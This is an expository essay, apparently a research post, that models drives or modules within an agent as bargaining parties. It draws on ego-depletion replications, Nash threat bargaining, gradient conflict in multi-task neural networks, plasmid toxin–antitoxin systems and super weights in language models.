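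Suppose that staying up is worth 6 at once and going to bed on time is worth 10 the next day, and that a person divides each reward by one plus the delay in days. This is how the next four nights look tonight:

| Night | Value tonight of staying up | Value tonight of going to bed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tomorrow | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| In two days | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| In three days | 1.5 | 2.0 |
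| All four | 12.5 | 12.8 |

The person would like to start going to bed on time tomorrow, but tomorrow the top row will apply again. According to Ainslie, the person can escape this by treating tonight's choice as a precedent. If staying up tonight means staying up on all four nights, going to bed is the better choice.

How well this works depends on the person's expectations. Going to bed gives up 1 tonight and gains about 1.33 over the next three nights, so it is worthwhile only if the person sees at least a 75% chance that tonight's choice will settle the others. Someone who puts the chance at 90% goes to bed. If a lapse lowers that estimate to 60%, going to bed no longer seems worthwhile, and the person lapses again.

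Ainslie calls this intertemporal bargaining and compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tomorrow's motive can't punish tonight's, which will be gone by then. Tonight's motive keeps to the deal because it has its own interest in what happens later. The loss of confidence after a lapse is an unusually credible fallback because nobody has to carry it out. It can also harm every later motive, much like the endless punishments discussed earlier, and the person may find it hard to end because confidence is difficult to restore by decision.

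Experiments have shown that linking choices together can increase patience, which supports part of the theory. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found in 2001 that students chose larger, later rewards more often when they treated a choice as one of a series. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats in 2003. These experiments don't show that a lapse undermines effort by changing what someone expects of their later self.

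### Effort that stops for other reasons

Effort also declines when no part of the agent is bargaining for better terms. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and three colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort reflects an opportunity cost. Some mental capacities can serve only one demanding task at a time, so a student who uses them for homework can't use them for something else. The better the alternative, the more effortful the homework feels, and the more likely the student is to stop. A phone on the desk therefore makes the same homework feel harder.

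An older explanation is that self-control draws on a resource that runs down with use, an effect known as ego depletion. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues had hungry volunteers eat radishes while resisting freshly baked chocolate cookies. They gave up on unsolvable puzzles after about 8 minutes, whereas volunteers who had been free to eat the cookies lasted about 19. In a 2010 review of the published studies, the average effect was d = 0.62, meaning that the groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations.

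Much larger experiments then found almost no effect. Teams led by Martin Hagger (2016), Kathleen Vohs (2021) and Junhua Dang (2021) each ran the same kind of test in many laboratories and fixed the analysis in advance.

| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

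Only Dang's result was statistically significant. With an effect of 0.62, a randomly chosen person who has just exercised self-control does worse than one who hasn't about 67% of the time. With an effect of 0.06, the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect.

This is strong evidence against a resource that a few minutes of self-control can noticeably drain, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a long day or a bad year. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported that people who did hard mental tasks for most of a day came to prefer quick, easy rewards, and that glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, had built up in a part of the brain involved in control. People who did easier versions showed neither change. In 2025 Grace Steward, Vikram Chib and a colleague found that repeated mental exertion made people less willing to do demanding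 mental work for money. This kind of fatigue is real, and burnout may involve a good deal of it.

### How to tell a strike from fatigue

Fatigue should lift with rest even if nothing else changes, while a strike should end when the terms improve, even without rest. Suppose somebody has worked every evening for months, seen no friends and lost the ability to concentrate. If a drive for company is withholding effort, a reliable promise of free weekends with friends should restore some concentration straight away. A week alone in bed should not help much, because the person would still have no company.

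One quick recovery wouldn't be conclusive, since tired people can often rally when something matters enough. The recovery would have to last and depend on which promise the person received. If a promise of money worked as well as an equally welcome promise of company, the cause would more likely be a general rise in motivation than a settlement with one neglected drive.

It is harder to distinguish a strike from lost credit or opportunity cost, because all three can respond to better terms.

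| Change, with everything else the same | Strike | Lost credit | Opportunity cost | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, on the old terms | Effort stays low | Effort stays low | Effort stays low | Effort returns |
| A reliable promise of better terms, without rest | Effort returns | Effort returns slowly, as plans succeed | Effort returns if the work now beats the alternatives | Effort stays low, apart from a brief rally |
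| Withholding can no longer affect later terms | Effort returns if working beats idling | Effort stays low | No change | No change |

The last row is the most informative. Strikers give up income now to get better terms later, so they have no reason to continue if nothing they do can change those terms. A visceral process that has stopped expecting anything from the planner would keep holding back. This difference would be hard to test in people but feasible to test in an artificial agent. An experimenter could train modules that need each other's contributions, then fix the terms permanently and see whether a module that had been holding back started to contribute again.

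### How good a fallback a stoppage is

Whether a component can stop contributing on its own depends on how the agent is built. A module that only casts votes has nothing to withhold. A component can halt the others' work on its own if it supplies something they need and can't replace, as may be true of alertness when the agent is studying.

An experimenter could measure the value of a stoppage in an artificial agent much as they could measure the value of a turn in control. That value would depend heavily on what the whole agent does during the stoppage. The rest drive gets 0.6 because an idle animal lies down. If idle animals wandered about instead, the drive might get 0.2, and its threat to withhold effort would be much weaker.

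Some kinds of stoppage are more credible than others. A component that deliberately works less to get better terms must bear the resulting loss, and the others may doubt that it will. Lost credit and lost confidence involve no such decision, so there is no question of whether the component will follow through. For the same reason, they offer less protection against bad treatment. The planner with the unlucky run of dates loses cooperation just as a careless one would, and it can learn only to make plans that produce results sooner.

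The rest drive can stop work repeatedly, but only as often as the agent's reserves allow. An animal rebuilds its fat by foraging, which is the work the rest drive has stopped, just as a union rebuilds its strike fund from wages. After a long stoppage, the rest drive must therefore cooperate for a while before it can credibly threaten another.

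## Damaging what all components use

A component that withholds effort takes away only its own contribution. It might also be able to damage something that every component needs. For example, hunger and curiosity rely on the same memory of the animal's surroundings. If hunger could scramble that memory, the animal would lose track of the unexplored places that curiosity drives it toward, but it might also forget where to find food.

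### Threats chosen for the harm they do

In Nash's model in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each party first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree. The threats determine the disagreement point, so each party chooses its threat for its effect on the bargain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes this as a game in which the players choose threats and receive the payoffs that the Nash bargaining solution then gives them.

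As in Chavas and Klein's households, a threat pays only if it would hurt the other party more than its maker. With a benefit of 1 and fallback payoffs that would otherwise be 0, a threat that would cost its maker c and the other party h gives its maker

1/2 + (h − c)/2

If hunger makes a threat with c = 0.1 and h = 0.5, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

Both parties can make such threats at once. If curiosity answers hunger's threat with one that would lower its own payoff by 0.2 and hunger's by 0.3, the fallbacks are −0.4 for hunger and −0.7 for curiosity, and hunger's share is 0.65. Neither drive carries out its threat, because they agree. Nash proved that with two parties such a contest has exactly one solution.

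### When sharing weakens the threat

Sharing tends to shrink the difference between h and c. If hunger and curiosity depend equally on the same memory, any damage to it harms them equally, and the threat is useless. Hunger needs to damage something that curiosity depends on more than hunger does.

| What hunger threatens to damage | Cost to hunger (c) | Cost to curiosity (h) | Hunger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
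| A memory that both need equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The same memory, but hunger has its own record of feeding sites | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Only the record of unexplored places | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Mainly the record of feeding sites | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Hunger wouldn't make the last threat, because it would do better by making no threat. Timing can also make c differ from h. If the animal has just eaten and its memory recovers by evening, the damage hurts hunger little but hurts curiosity all afternoon.

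### Whether a bargain should reward threats

A rule that rewards threats gives everyone a reason to find new ways of doing harm. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives the example of someone who gains access to an action they don't care about but the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid. Here c is 0 and h is $1,000, so they can demand $500 not to take the action.

Diffractor objects that the parties choose these threats only because they expect the other side to give in. If the talks failed, a party whose threat also hurt itself would wish it had planned something else. Diffractor therefore suggests a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing, and then they split the gains equally. Under that rule, hunger no longer makes its threat when c = 0.1, because scrambling the memory would only make hunger worse off once the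 talks had failed. The shares go back to 0.5 each.

Diffractor presents this as a partial answer. There may be many such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them, and with three or more parties it is unclear what a coalition could expect from the rest. Commenters also objected that a party that can commit in advance may do best by committing to the threat, because the other side will then give in. One commenter proposed that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down. That is hard to observe if the parties always agree, so the commenter suggested using the occasions when they don't.

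This seems right for components, because a component can still carry out a threat that the formula leaves out. Suppose training has produced a hunger module that scrambles the memory whenever it gets less than 0.6. Curiosity can accept 0.4 or lose 0.5, whatever disagreement point a theorist prefers. A designer who dislikes this outcome would do better to give curiosity a private copy of the memory, or stop hunger from writing to the shared one, than to change the disagreement point.

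A component may be unable to commit itself to a threat, because it has nothing like Nash's umpire to enforce it. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining step by step, with and without commitment, and recovered the standard results only by adding further assumptions. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found enforcement much less of a problem in repeated games where the parties can sign contracts, which drives cannot do.

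A component doesn't need to commit itself to causing damage if the damage benefits it. Suppose the memory has limited room, and hunger fills it with feeding sites at the expense of unexplored places. If this raises hunger's payoff by 0.1 and lowers curiosity's payoff by 0.3, then c is −0.1 and hunger's share is 0.7. Hunger would do this anyway once cooperation stopped, so the threat also passes Diffractor's test. The two best-studied kinds of damage, one in brains and one in artificial networks, are more like this than like sabotage.

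### Overstating a need

Brain systems that compete for limited resources may gain by exaggerating what they need. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a person who does three things at once, such as lifting an object while looking and listening. A separate system performs each task, and a coordinator divides a fixed amount of processing resources among them. The coordinator knows what the motor task needs, but only the visual and auditory systems know how difficult their own tasks are. Each system cares only about its own task, and the coordinator has no separate reward to offer for honesty.

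Suppose the supply is 1, the motor system needs all of it, and the visual and auditory systems need 0.6 each. If the loss on each task is the square of its shortfall, the coordinator minimizes the total loss by leaving every system 0.4 short, giving the motor system 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. But if the coordinator accepts every report as true and the visual system reports a need of 0.9, it will give the visual system 0.4, the auditory system 0.1 and the motor system 0.5. The visual system doubles its allocation, while the total loss rises from 0.48 to 0.54. The false report has degraded the coordinator's information, on which every system's allocation depends.

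Alonso and colleagues prove that the coordinator's best rule is to give each system what it requests, up to a cap that depends only on the other system's request. If each system's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their formula guarantees each system 0.2. The visual system can get more only if the auditory system needs less than 0.2. If the auditory system needs 0.05, for example, the visual system's cap rises to 0.3. A system has no reason to exaggerate its need, because doing so can't raise its own cap.

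This honesty lowers performance, since the coordinator can't give a system extra resources just because its task is unusually hard. Easy visual and auditory tasks get everything they need, even when the motor task could make better use of some of those resources, and hard ones get far too little. In one example from Alonso and colleagues, overall performance is about 20% lower than a fully informed coordinator could achieve. Simpler rules that always put one system first are about 60% worse.

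The systems don't need to send messages. The coordinator can supply each one at a steady rate until it stops consuming, then redirect the flow to the others. A system doesn't have to know that the others exist, and Alonso and colleagues think it probably takes no account of the future. Such a system could take too much under a badly designed rule, but it could hardly threaten another system. Its guaranteed 0.2 resembles a fallback payoff, but it comes from the coordinator's rule and would disappear with it.

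The evidence for the model is indirect. People respond more slowly and make more mistakes when they do two tasks at once, which suggests a limited capacity. Parts of the prefrontal cortex also become more active, which could reflect a coordinator at work, though Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that the role of these regions is uncertain. They cite studies in which self-control seemed to use up glucose, but those studies belong to the ego-depletion literature, whose central effect almost vanished in large replications.

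### Interference in a shared network

In an artificial neural network trained on several tasks, the tasks share the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. At each step, training calculates for each task the change in the weights that would reduce its error fastest. If g_A and g_B are these directions for tasks A and B, a small step of size η along g_A lowers A's error by about η(g_A · g_A) and changes B's error by about

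−η(g_A · g_B)

When the two directions conflict, g_A · g_B is negative and a step for A raises B's error. For example, in a network with two weights, where g_A = (2, 1), g_B = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1, a step for A lowers A's error by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.1.

According to *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026), in 2018 Sener and Koltun treated training on several tasks as a problem with competing objectives, and in 2020 Yu and colleagues identified conflicting gradients as a key obstacle. Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of one task's step that works against another task. In the example, it changes A's step to (1.5, 1.5), which lowers A's error by 0.45 and leaves B's unchanged. Other methods rescale the gradients, limit the harm done to the worst-off task, or apply the Nash bargaining solution to each update.

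*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured this conflict between prompt templates, which are different ways of wording an input, instead of between tasks. In two Llama language models, the gradients for different templates conflicted in sign 56% to 62% of the time throughout training, mostly in the early layers. Gradients can be misleading, though. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that gradient similarity predicts the benefit of joint training (r = 0.71), but argues that gradients reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples.

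Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, measured the harm directly by training a small language model on one of four skills at a time, then testing it on all four. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Skill trained | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
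| Maths | +2.4 | −6.9 | −16.0 | −2.6 |
| Science | −7.4 | +8.6 | −21.0 | −4.5 |
| Logic | −3.6 | +1.1 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Code | −2.4 | +3.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Some of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, but the harm is clearly lopsided. Training on science cut accuracy in logic from 31% to 10%, while training on logic didn't reduce accuracy in science. Sharing a network therefore doesn't guarantee that c is close to h.

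A much larger study of languages suggests the same. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others when a model learns both. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Across all pairs, the effect of language A on language B was almost uncorrelated with the effect of B on A (r = −0.11). The effects were much more symmetrical for languages that share a family and a script, such as French and Spanish. If the same holds for components, those that use a representation in similar ways will have the least to gain by threatening to damage it.

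To find where in a network the damage happens, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, identified the parts that mattered most for tasks such as translation and judging the sentiment of a review. The more of these parts two dissimilar tasks shared, the more training on one tended to hurt the other. When they froze the shared parts during training on the first task, performance on the second was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary training. Some of that improvement may have come simply from changing less of the network, since ordinary training updated all of it.

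Tasks can also interfere because a network stores more features (properties such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the directions representing the features must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up others that are active. If two directions overlap by 0.3, an active feature with a value of 1 adds 0.3 to the reading of the other. A network can filter out much of this interference when features are rarely active together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that overlap can even help when features tend to occur together. But *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that changing one overlapping feature inevitably disturbs the others. A component that could alter its own features might therefore damage another's without having access to them.

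Interference from sharing can be avoided. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on all four skills in succession by supervised fine-tuning, its average performance fell 23.1% below that of the original model. Training on a mixture of the same skills raised it by 7.4%. Training on them in succession by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, raised it by 24.9%, and the weight changes for different skills were almost at right angles to each other. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models lose less from each added language. They estimated that a model could handle four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it were 1.4 times as large and trained on 2.74 times as much text.

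### Side effects and threats

Training on science damaged logic no matter how the network treated science. Such harm gives a component no bargaining power, because the other components can't avoid it by offering better terms. The harm becomes a threat only if the component does more damage when it is treated badly than when it is treated well.

Ordinary training tends to work the other way. If a designer gives science less weight, science contributes less to each update and so does less damage to logic. A neglected task does regain some influence as its error grows, because a larger error often produces a larger gradient. With a squared-error loss, for example, doubling the error doubles the gradient if everything else stays the same. The larger gradient may harm the other tasks, but it acts to improve the neglected task, much as a neglected need in the grid-world agent gained influence over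 where the agent went.

In these experiments, a task could respond to its treatment only through its error. A module with its own reward and permission to write to a shared memory might learn to corrupt the memory whenever the other modules ignored it, if they then acted in ways that raised its reward. To test for this, an experimenter could vary how well the module was treated while keeping its error the same, and measure how much damage it did. The experimenter could then stop the other modules from making concessions. If the module was using damage as a threat, it should gradually stop, whereas damage that was a side effect would continue.

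### What damage is worth as a fallback

A component can cause damage on its own if it can alter something the others use. Hunger, for example, could do so if it could write to the shared memory. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the visual system could distort the allocation on its own under a naive rule, but not under the cap.

The damage is easy to measure in an artificial agent, where an experimenter can corrupt a copy of the shared memory and record what each module loses. In the two-drive example with δ at 0.5, two drives with fallbacks of 0.5 could not reach a deal, because each needed about 56% of the day. Suppose hunger will also scramble the memory whenever the deal ends, which lowers its own fallback to 0.4 and curiosity's to 0. Hunger then needs only 49% of the day and curiosity 25%, so a deal is possible with hunger's share anywhere from 49% to 75%. But the threat also lowers the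 least hunger would accept, because it worsens hunger's own fallback.

The weak point of this threat is its credibility. After curiosity breaks the deal, hunger loses 0.1 a day by scrambling the memory and gains nothing. If the damage is reversible, both drives would gain by repairing it. If it is permanent, they can't undo it, but hunger must still be willing to inflict it, and afterwards it has nothing left to threaten. A fixed response built in by evolution or training would ensure that hunger carries out the threat, as it would for the violent threats in Chavas and Klein's households.

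A better fallback for hunger is to overwrite the memory for its own benefit, which it would want to do whether or not curiosity gave in. Hunger can also overwrite the memory again, as long as curiosity keeps exploring and restoring what the animal has forgotten.

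## Triggering a breakdown of the whole agent

Scrambling a shared memory still leaves the animal able to act. A component that killed the animal or left it unable to act would reduce every drive's payoff to nothing.

In the two-drive example, this makes v 0 for both drives. The threshold is then the lowest in the original table, and an equal split lasts whenever δ is at least 0.293.

A breakdown that leaves both drives with nothing removes any advantage that one of them had. The rest drive got about 73% of the day when the alternative was a stoppage, because the animal would then lie in its burrow, which suited the rest drive. If the alternative were the animal's death, the Nash bargaining solution would give the rest drive half the day.

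### A threat that leaves something to chance

A component that destroys its agent also destroys itself. Suppose hunger has broken the deal and now takes 90% of every day. Curiosity's remaining 10% is worth only 0.316 a day, but that is better than nothing, so curiosity would lose by destroying the animal. Unlike endless fighting, death can't be renegotiated afterwards, but hunger has no reason to expect curiosity to cause it.

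The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way around this in 1960, when the obvious example was nuclear war. A party that would never choose disaster can still create a risk of it. Schelling wrote that in such a threat "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control", because accidents or third parties may determine the outcome.

Let δ be 0.9. Hunger's 90% of every day is then worth 9.49 in total, and hunger would lose 2.42 by going back to an equal split. A 26% risk of death is enough to make it give way, since its expected loss from that risk is 2.47. Curiosity's expected loss from the same risk is only 0.82, because its share is smaller, and it would gain 3.91 from an equal split. If the old split continues whenever hunger holds out and the animal survives, curiosity should take the risk when there is at least a 17% chance that hunger will give way. Committing itself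 to certain death whenever hunger holds out would be worthwhile only if that chance were at least 45%.

Herrera, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise*, studied how such a risk affects a longer negotiation, with the Brexit votes and US debt-ceiling disputes in mind. Each round of their model begins with a random proposal, which passes only if both parties accept it. An even-handed deal is worth 1 to each party. A deal that suits one party perfectly is worth 2 to it and 0 to the other, and having no deal yet is worth 0 to both. Each rejection carries a small chance of a crisis, which is worse for both parties than having no deal.

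The table applies their formulas to very patient parties (a discount factor of 0.99 per round).

| Risk of crisis after each rejection | Crisis payoffs (A, B) | Chance that a proposal passes | Expected payoffs (A, B) | Chance that talks end in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6% | 0.91, 0.91 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.5, −0.5 | 15.0% | 0.87, 0.87 | 5.4% |
| 1% | −0.2, −0.8 | 15.0% | 1.02, 0.72 | 5.4% |

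The risk makes agreement easier, as Schelling's argument suggests. But when a crisis would hurt both parties equally, the risk favours neither, and here it leaves both worse off because the harm from crises exceeds the gain from quicker agreement. Herrera and colleagues prove that a small risk lowers the parties' joint payoff whenever they would otherwise have rejected at least half of all proposals. It raises the joint payoff only when they were already likely to agree. In the last row, A still gains from the risk because a crisis would hurt A less than B.

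Herrera and colleagues take the size of the risk as given and do not address why anyone would believe the threat. That question matters less inside an animal, where a conflict between drives can be dangerous without any intent. For example, a hawk may catch an animal that hesitates in the open between food and shelter.

The danger of a breakdown mostly weakens the drive that is comfortable during the conflict. In the stoppage between the rest drive and the work drive, the rest drive was getting 0.6 a day and the work drive 0.1. With δ at 0.9, the rest drive would accept no less than 41% of the day. If the animal also has a 5% chance of starving after each day of the stoppage, that minimum falls to 22%, while the work drive's minimum falls only from about 4% to 3%.

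### A poison that outlasts its antidote

Bacteria are the clearest biological example of a threat to destroy the whole agent. Many carry plasmids, DNA molecules that replicate separately from the chromosome. *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* (Dewan and Uecker, 2023) describes the simplest plasmids as effectively parasites. Others carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance. Some plasmids can also copy themselves into other cells, so they may spread even when they burden the cell they are in.

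A bacterium can lose its plasmid by accident when it divides. If a cell starts with two copies, doubles them and distributes the four at random, one daughter will get none in one division out of eight. That daughter no longer bears the cost of the plasmid, and its descendants may outgrow their relatives. Many plasmids carry a pair of genes that works against this. Gerdes, Rasmussen and Molin (1986), in *Unique type of plasmid maintenance function*, described one such pair, *hok* (host killing) and *sok* (suppressor of killing). In a typical toxin–antitoxin system, the killing happens in four steps:

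1. While the plasmid is present, the cell keeps making a toxin and an antitoxin that neutralises it.
2. When the cell divides, a daughter without the plasmid inherits some of both substances but can't make more.
3. The antitoxin breaks down faster than the toxin. Suppose the daughter starts with two units of antitoxin and one of toxin, and their half-lives are 30 minutes and four hours. After an hour it has 0.5 units of antitoxin and 0.84 of toxin, so some of the toxin is free to act.
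4. The free toxin attacks something the cell needs. The toxin of a system called *ccd* causes breaks in its DNA, for example, while the Hok toxin makes holes in its inner membrane.

For decades, the evidence that this happens after ordinary plasmid loss was indirect. *Plasmid co-infection*, a review of how plasmids share cells, cautioned that the toxins' effects generally seemed reversible and that researchers had seen killing only when they made cells overproduce the toxins.

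In *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems*, Fraikin and Van Melderen (2024) filmed cells carrying a fluorescently marked plasmid through about 30,000 divisions with the *ccd* genes on the plasmid and a similar number without them. Cells lost the plasmid 31 times with the genes and 29 times without, so *ccd* does not prevent the loss. But only the cells that had lost a plasmid with *ccd* showed signs of DNA damage afterwards. When they forced a whole population to lose the plasmid, the number of viable cells fell by 68% if the plasmid carried *ccd* and did not fall otherwise. Some cells repaired their DNA and started growing again. Six other toxin–antitoxin systems were more lethal.

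### What a plasmid gains from killing its host

Killing the daughter cell doesn't bring the lost plasmid back, so it is not obvious why the system evolved. In 2000 Tim Cooper and Jack Heinemann investigated this question by making plasmids with a toxin–antitoxin system compete against otherwise identical plasmids without one. *The coevolution of toxin and antitoxin genes* (Rankin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that the plasmid with the toxin lost when the two were in separate lines of cells and couldn't move between them, but drove the other out when both were in the same cells.

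Plasmids this similar can't stay together for long, so after some divisions most cells have only one kind. A cell left with only the harmless plasmid has lost the antitoxin, so it dies and the harmless plasmid is lost with it. *Within host competition selects for plasmid encoded toxin–antitoxin systems* (Cooper, Paixao and Heinemann, 2010) developed this explanation further.

The killing can also pay without a second plasmid, if relatives of the lost plasmid benefit from the death. In the model by Rankin and colleagues, a toxin–antitoxin plasmid spreads if

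relatedness × rate of plasmid loss > cost of carrying the system

Relatedness is 1 if a cell with the same plasmid always takes the dead cell's place, and 0 if a random member of the population does. In one of their examples, cells lose the plasmid at a rate of 0.0003 an hour and the system lowers fitness by 0.0001 an hour. With a relatedness of 0.75, relatedness times the loss rate is 0.000225, and the plasmid with the system takes over. With a relatedness of 0.1, the product is 0.00003, and plasmids without the system take over.

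The threat can also become useless. If the antitoxin gene gets into the chromosome, a cell can lose the plasmid and survive. These resistant cells can spread, and once they are common, a plasmid without the toxin does better than one with it because it avoids the burden of making the toxin. Rankin and colleagues predict that under some conditions the population will cycle between plasmids with the toxin, resistant cells, plasmids without the toxin and ordinary cells.

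Effe, Santer and colleagues (2025), in *The combination of active partitioning and toxin-antitoxin systems*, made plasmids compete inside the same cells. Adding a toxin–antitoxin system to an unstable plasmid helped it displace the original version. The most successful plasmids also had a partitioning system, which moves copies into both daughter cells. The combination suits an automatic threat because partitioning makes accidental plasmid loss rarer without reducing the harm to cells that do lose the plasmid.

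A plasmid's threat is therefore credible even though the plasmid has no foresight. The response evolved by selection, and by the time the toxin acts, the plasmid is no longer in the cell to stop it. The threat benefits copies of the plasmid in other cells, not the one that was lost.

I would not expect evolution to have built a similar threat into hunger. A plasmid and a chromosome can leave descendants separately, whereas the genes behind an animal's hunger and curiosity mostly pass to its offspring together. A hunger drive that killed a badly behaved animal would usually destroy the genes for hunger along with the genes for curiosity, and the death would not make more room for copies of one than of the other. Genes within an animal can also conflict, so such a threat isn't impossible, but it would need a special explanation. The same applies to modules in an artificial agent if training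 rewards them only for what the whole agent achieves.

### Animals that get stuck

Animals with conflicting drives sometimes stop, which might look like a milder version of the same threat. In the 1940s, the psychologist Neal Miller and his colleagues studied rats that had learned to run down an alley to food and had then been shocked at the food. The rats tended to run part of the way and stop.

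Miller's explanation was that fear grows faster than the attraction of food as the rat gets closer. Suppose that d metres from the food, the attraction is 10 − d and the fear is 14 − 3d. At three metres the attraction is stronger (7 against 5), so the rat advances. At one metre the fear is stronger (11 against 9), so it retreats. It ends up two metres from the food, where both are 8.

Other animals do something that seems irrelevant, which biologists call displacement behaviour. Niko Tinbergen described cocks that peck at the ground during a fight as if feeding, and sticklebacks that dig in the sand at the border between two territories. In 1958, based on their work on preening in terns, J. van Iersel and A. Bol proposed that two evenly matched drives suppress each other and so allow a third to take over. A tern driven both to sit on its eggs and to flee might preen because neither of these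 stronger drives is in control.

If that is right, hunger and fear are deadlocked. Both get little while the rat stands in the alley, but neither has stopped the rat to punish the other. Hunger still pushes it toward the food, and fear still pushes it away. A slightly hungrier rat would move closer, whatever fear had done to hunger in the past. Carrying out a threat would depend on that past, because it would have to follow a breach.

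A deadlock can still serve as a fallback. If hunger and fear could reach a compromise, perhaps a quick dash to the food and back, the prospect of standing stuck in the alley would give both a reason to keep to it. The preening drive would gain if the compromise failed, since it does best while the other two are deadlocked.

Not all freezing involves a deadlock. An animal that freezes when it sees a predator may be doing what fear favours, because keeping still makes it harder to spot. Burnout differs from both cases, since in Salamon's model the visceral processes still get their walks and meals.

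### Being indispensable

Some components could bring down the whole agent by disappearing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case. They set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and the model began to produce gibberish. The table gives its average accuracy on a set of standard tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower perplexity means better prediction).

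| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it helps produce one exceptionally large value that persists through the rest of the network. Without it, the model assigns far too much probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, but with the weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

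Later studies found similar weak points. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, destroyed models' language ability by disabling three to ten neurons. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 expert modules in one Qwen model made its output repetitive and uninformative.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models by removing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, they removed the largest weights of the same type and found no effect. This shows that size alone doesn't make a weight critical, but the second five models may have critical weights elsewhere.

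None of these parts is making a threat. A super weight multiplies its input by the same number whatever the rest of the network does, so it can't withdraw its contribution in response to a bad outcome. It also has no goal or reward of its own that would make an outcome bad for it.

The comparison with plasmids is less straightforward, because losing a plasmid or a super weight can make the whole system fail. Fraikin and Van Melderen's bacteria grew normally after losing a plasmid without toxin genes, so the cell did not need the plasmid. The toxin system makes losing the plasmid harmful, and selection favoured the system because of that harm. A super weight, however, is something the network was using, and there is no sign that training made it critical in order to protect it from removal.

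Being indispensable can still bring a part better treatment. When Yu and colleagues compressed models by storing the weights less precisely, they kept the super weights at high precision. Engineers do this because they want the model to work. An indispensable component gains bargaining power only if it can also make its contribution depend on what the others do. A drive that could do this would be like a legislator whose vote is needed to pass any proposal.

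The component may also be replaceable. *Superweight Surgery* deleted a super weight from a small language model and then trained a small patch, which recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch did the original weight's work in a different way, without restoring the weight itself. A component that relied on being irreplaceable would lose its advantage, as a plasmid does when the chromosome acquires the antitoxin.

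### How good a fallback a breakdown is

A component can trigger a breakdown on its own if the agent can't work without something it controls, or if it carries something like a toxin. A deadlock is a weaker example of a breakdown that one component can trigger alone, because fear can stop the rat only when hunger is about equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger of the two determines what the rat does.

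A complete breakdown is the easiest fallback to value, because every component gets nothing. A risk of breakdown is harder to value, because it depends on how likely the breakdown is and on what each component would get if the conflict continued without one.

Credibility is the main weakness. A component that weighs the consequences would rather accept a bad deal than destroy the agent, so the breakdown has to be automatic or partly random. In both cases, the agent can break down when nobody has broken a deal. Suppose an automatic response kills the animal after any breach, but also goes off by mistake on one day in a hundred. With δ at 0.9, an equal split would then be worth about 6.5 to each drive instead of 7.1, even if both kept to it.

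The agent's death is permanent, so it meets the condition that a fallback must last, but a component can trigger it only once. A plasmid can carry out its threat repeatedly because it has copies in other cells. To repeat its threat, a drive would need a breakdown from which the animal recovers, such as a day of paralysis. It would then have to give up that day each time another drive broke the deal.

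## Fallbacks fixed by a designer or theorist

The rest drive's threat to stop work was strong because an idle animal lies down. In an artificial agent, a designer decides what happens when the components fail to agree. A theorist who models a mind as bargaining parties can likewise choose what each party gets if they fail to agree.

A designer can build the fallback into the agent so that it takes effect when the components disagree. A theorist's fallback may exist only in a formula, but it can still determine the resulting recommendation.

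### Moral theories as bargaining parties

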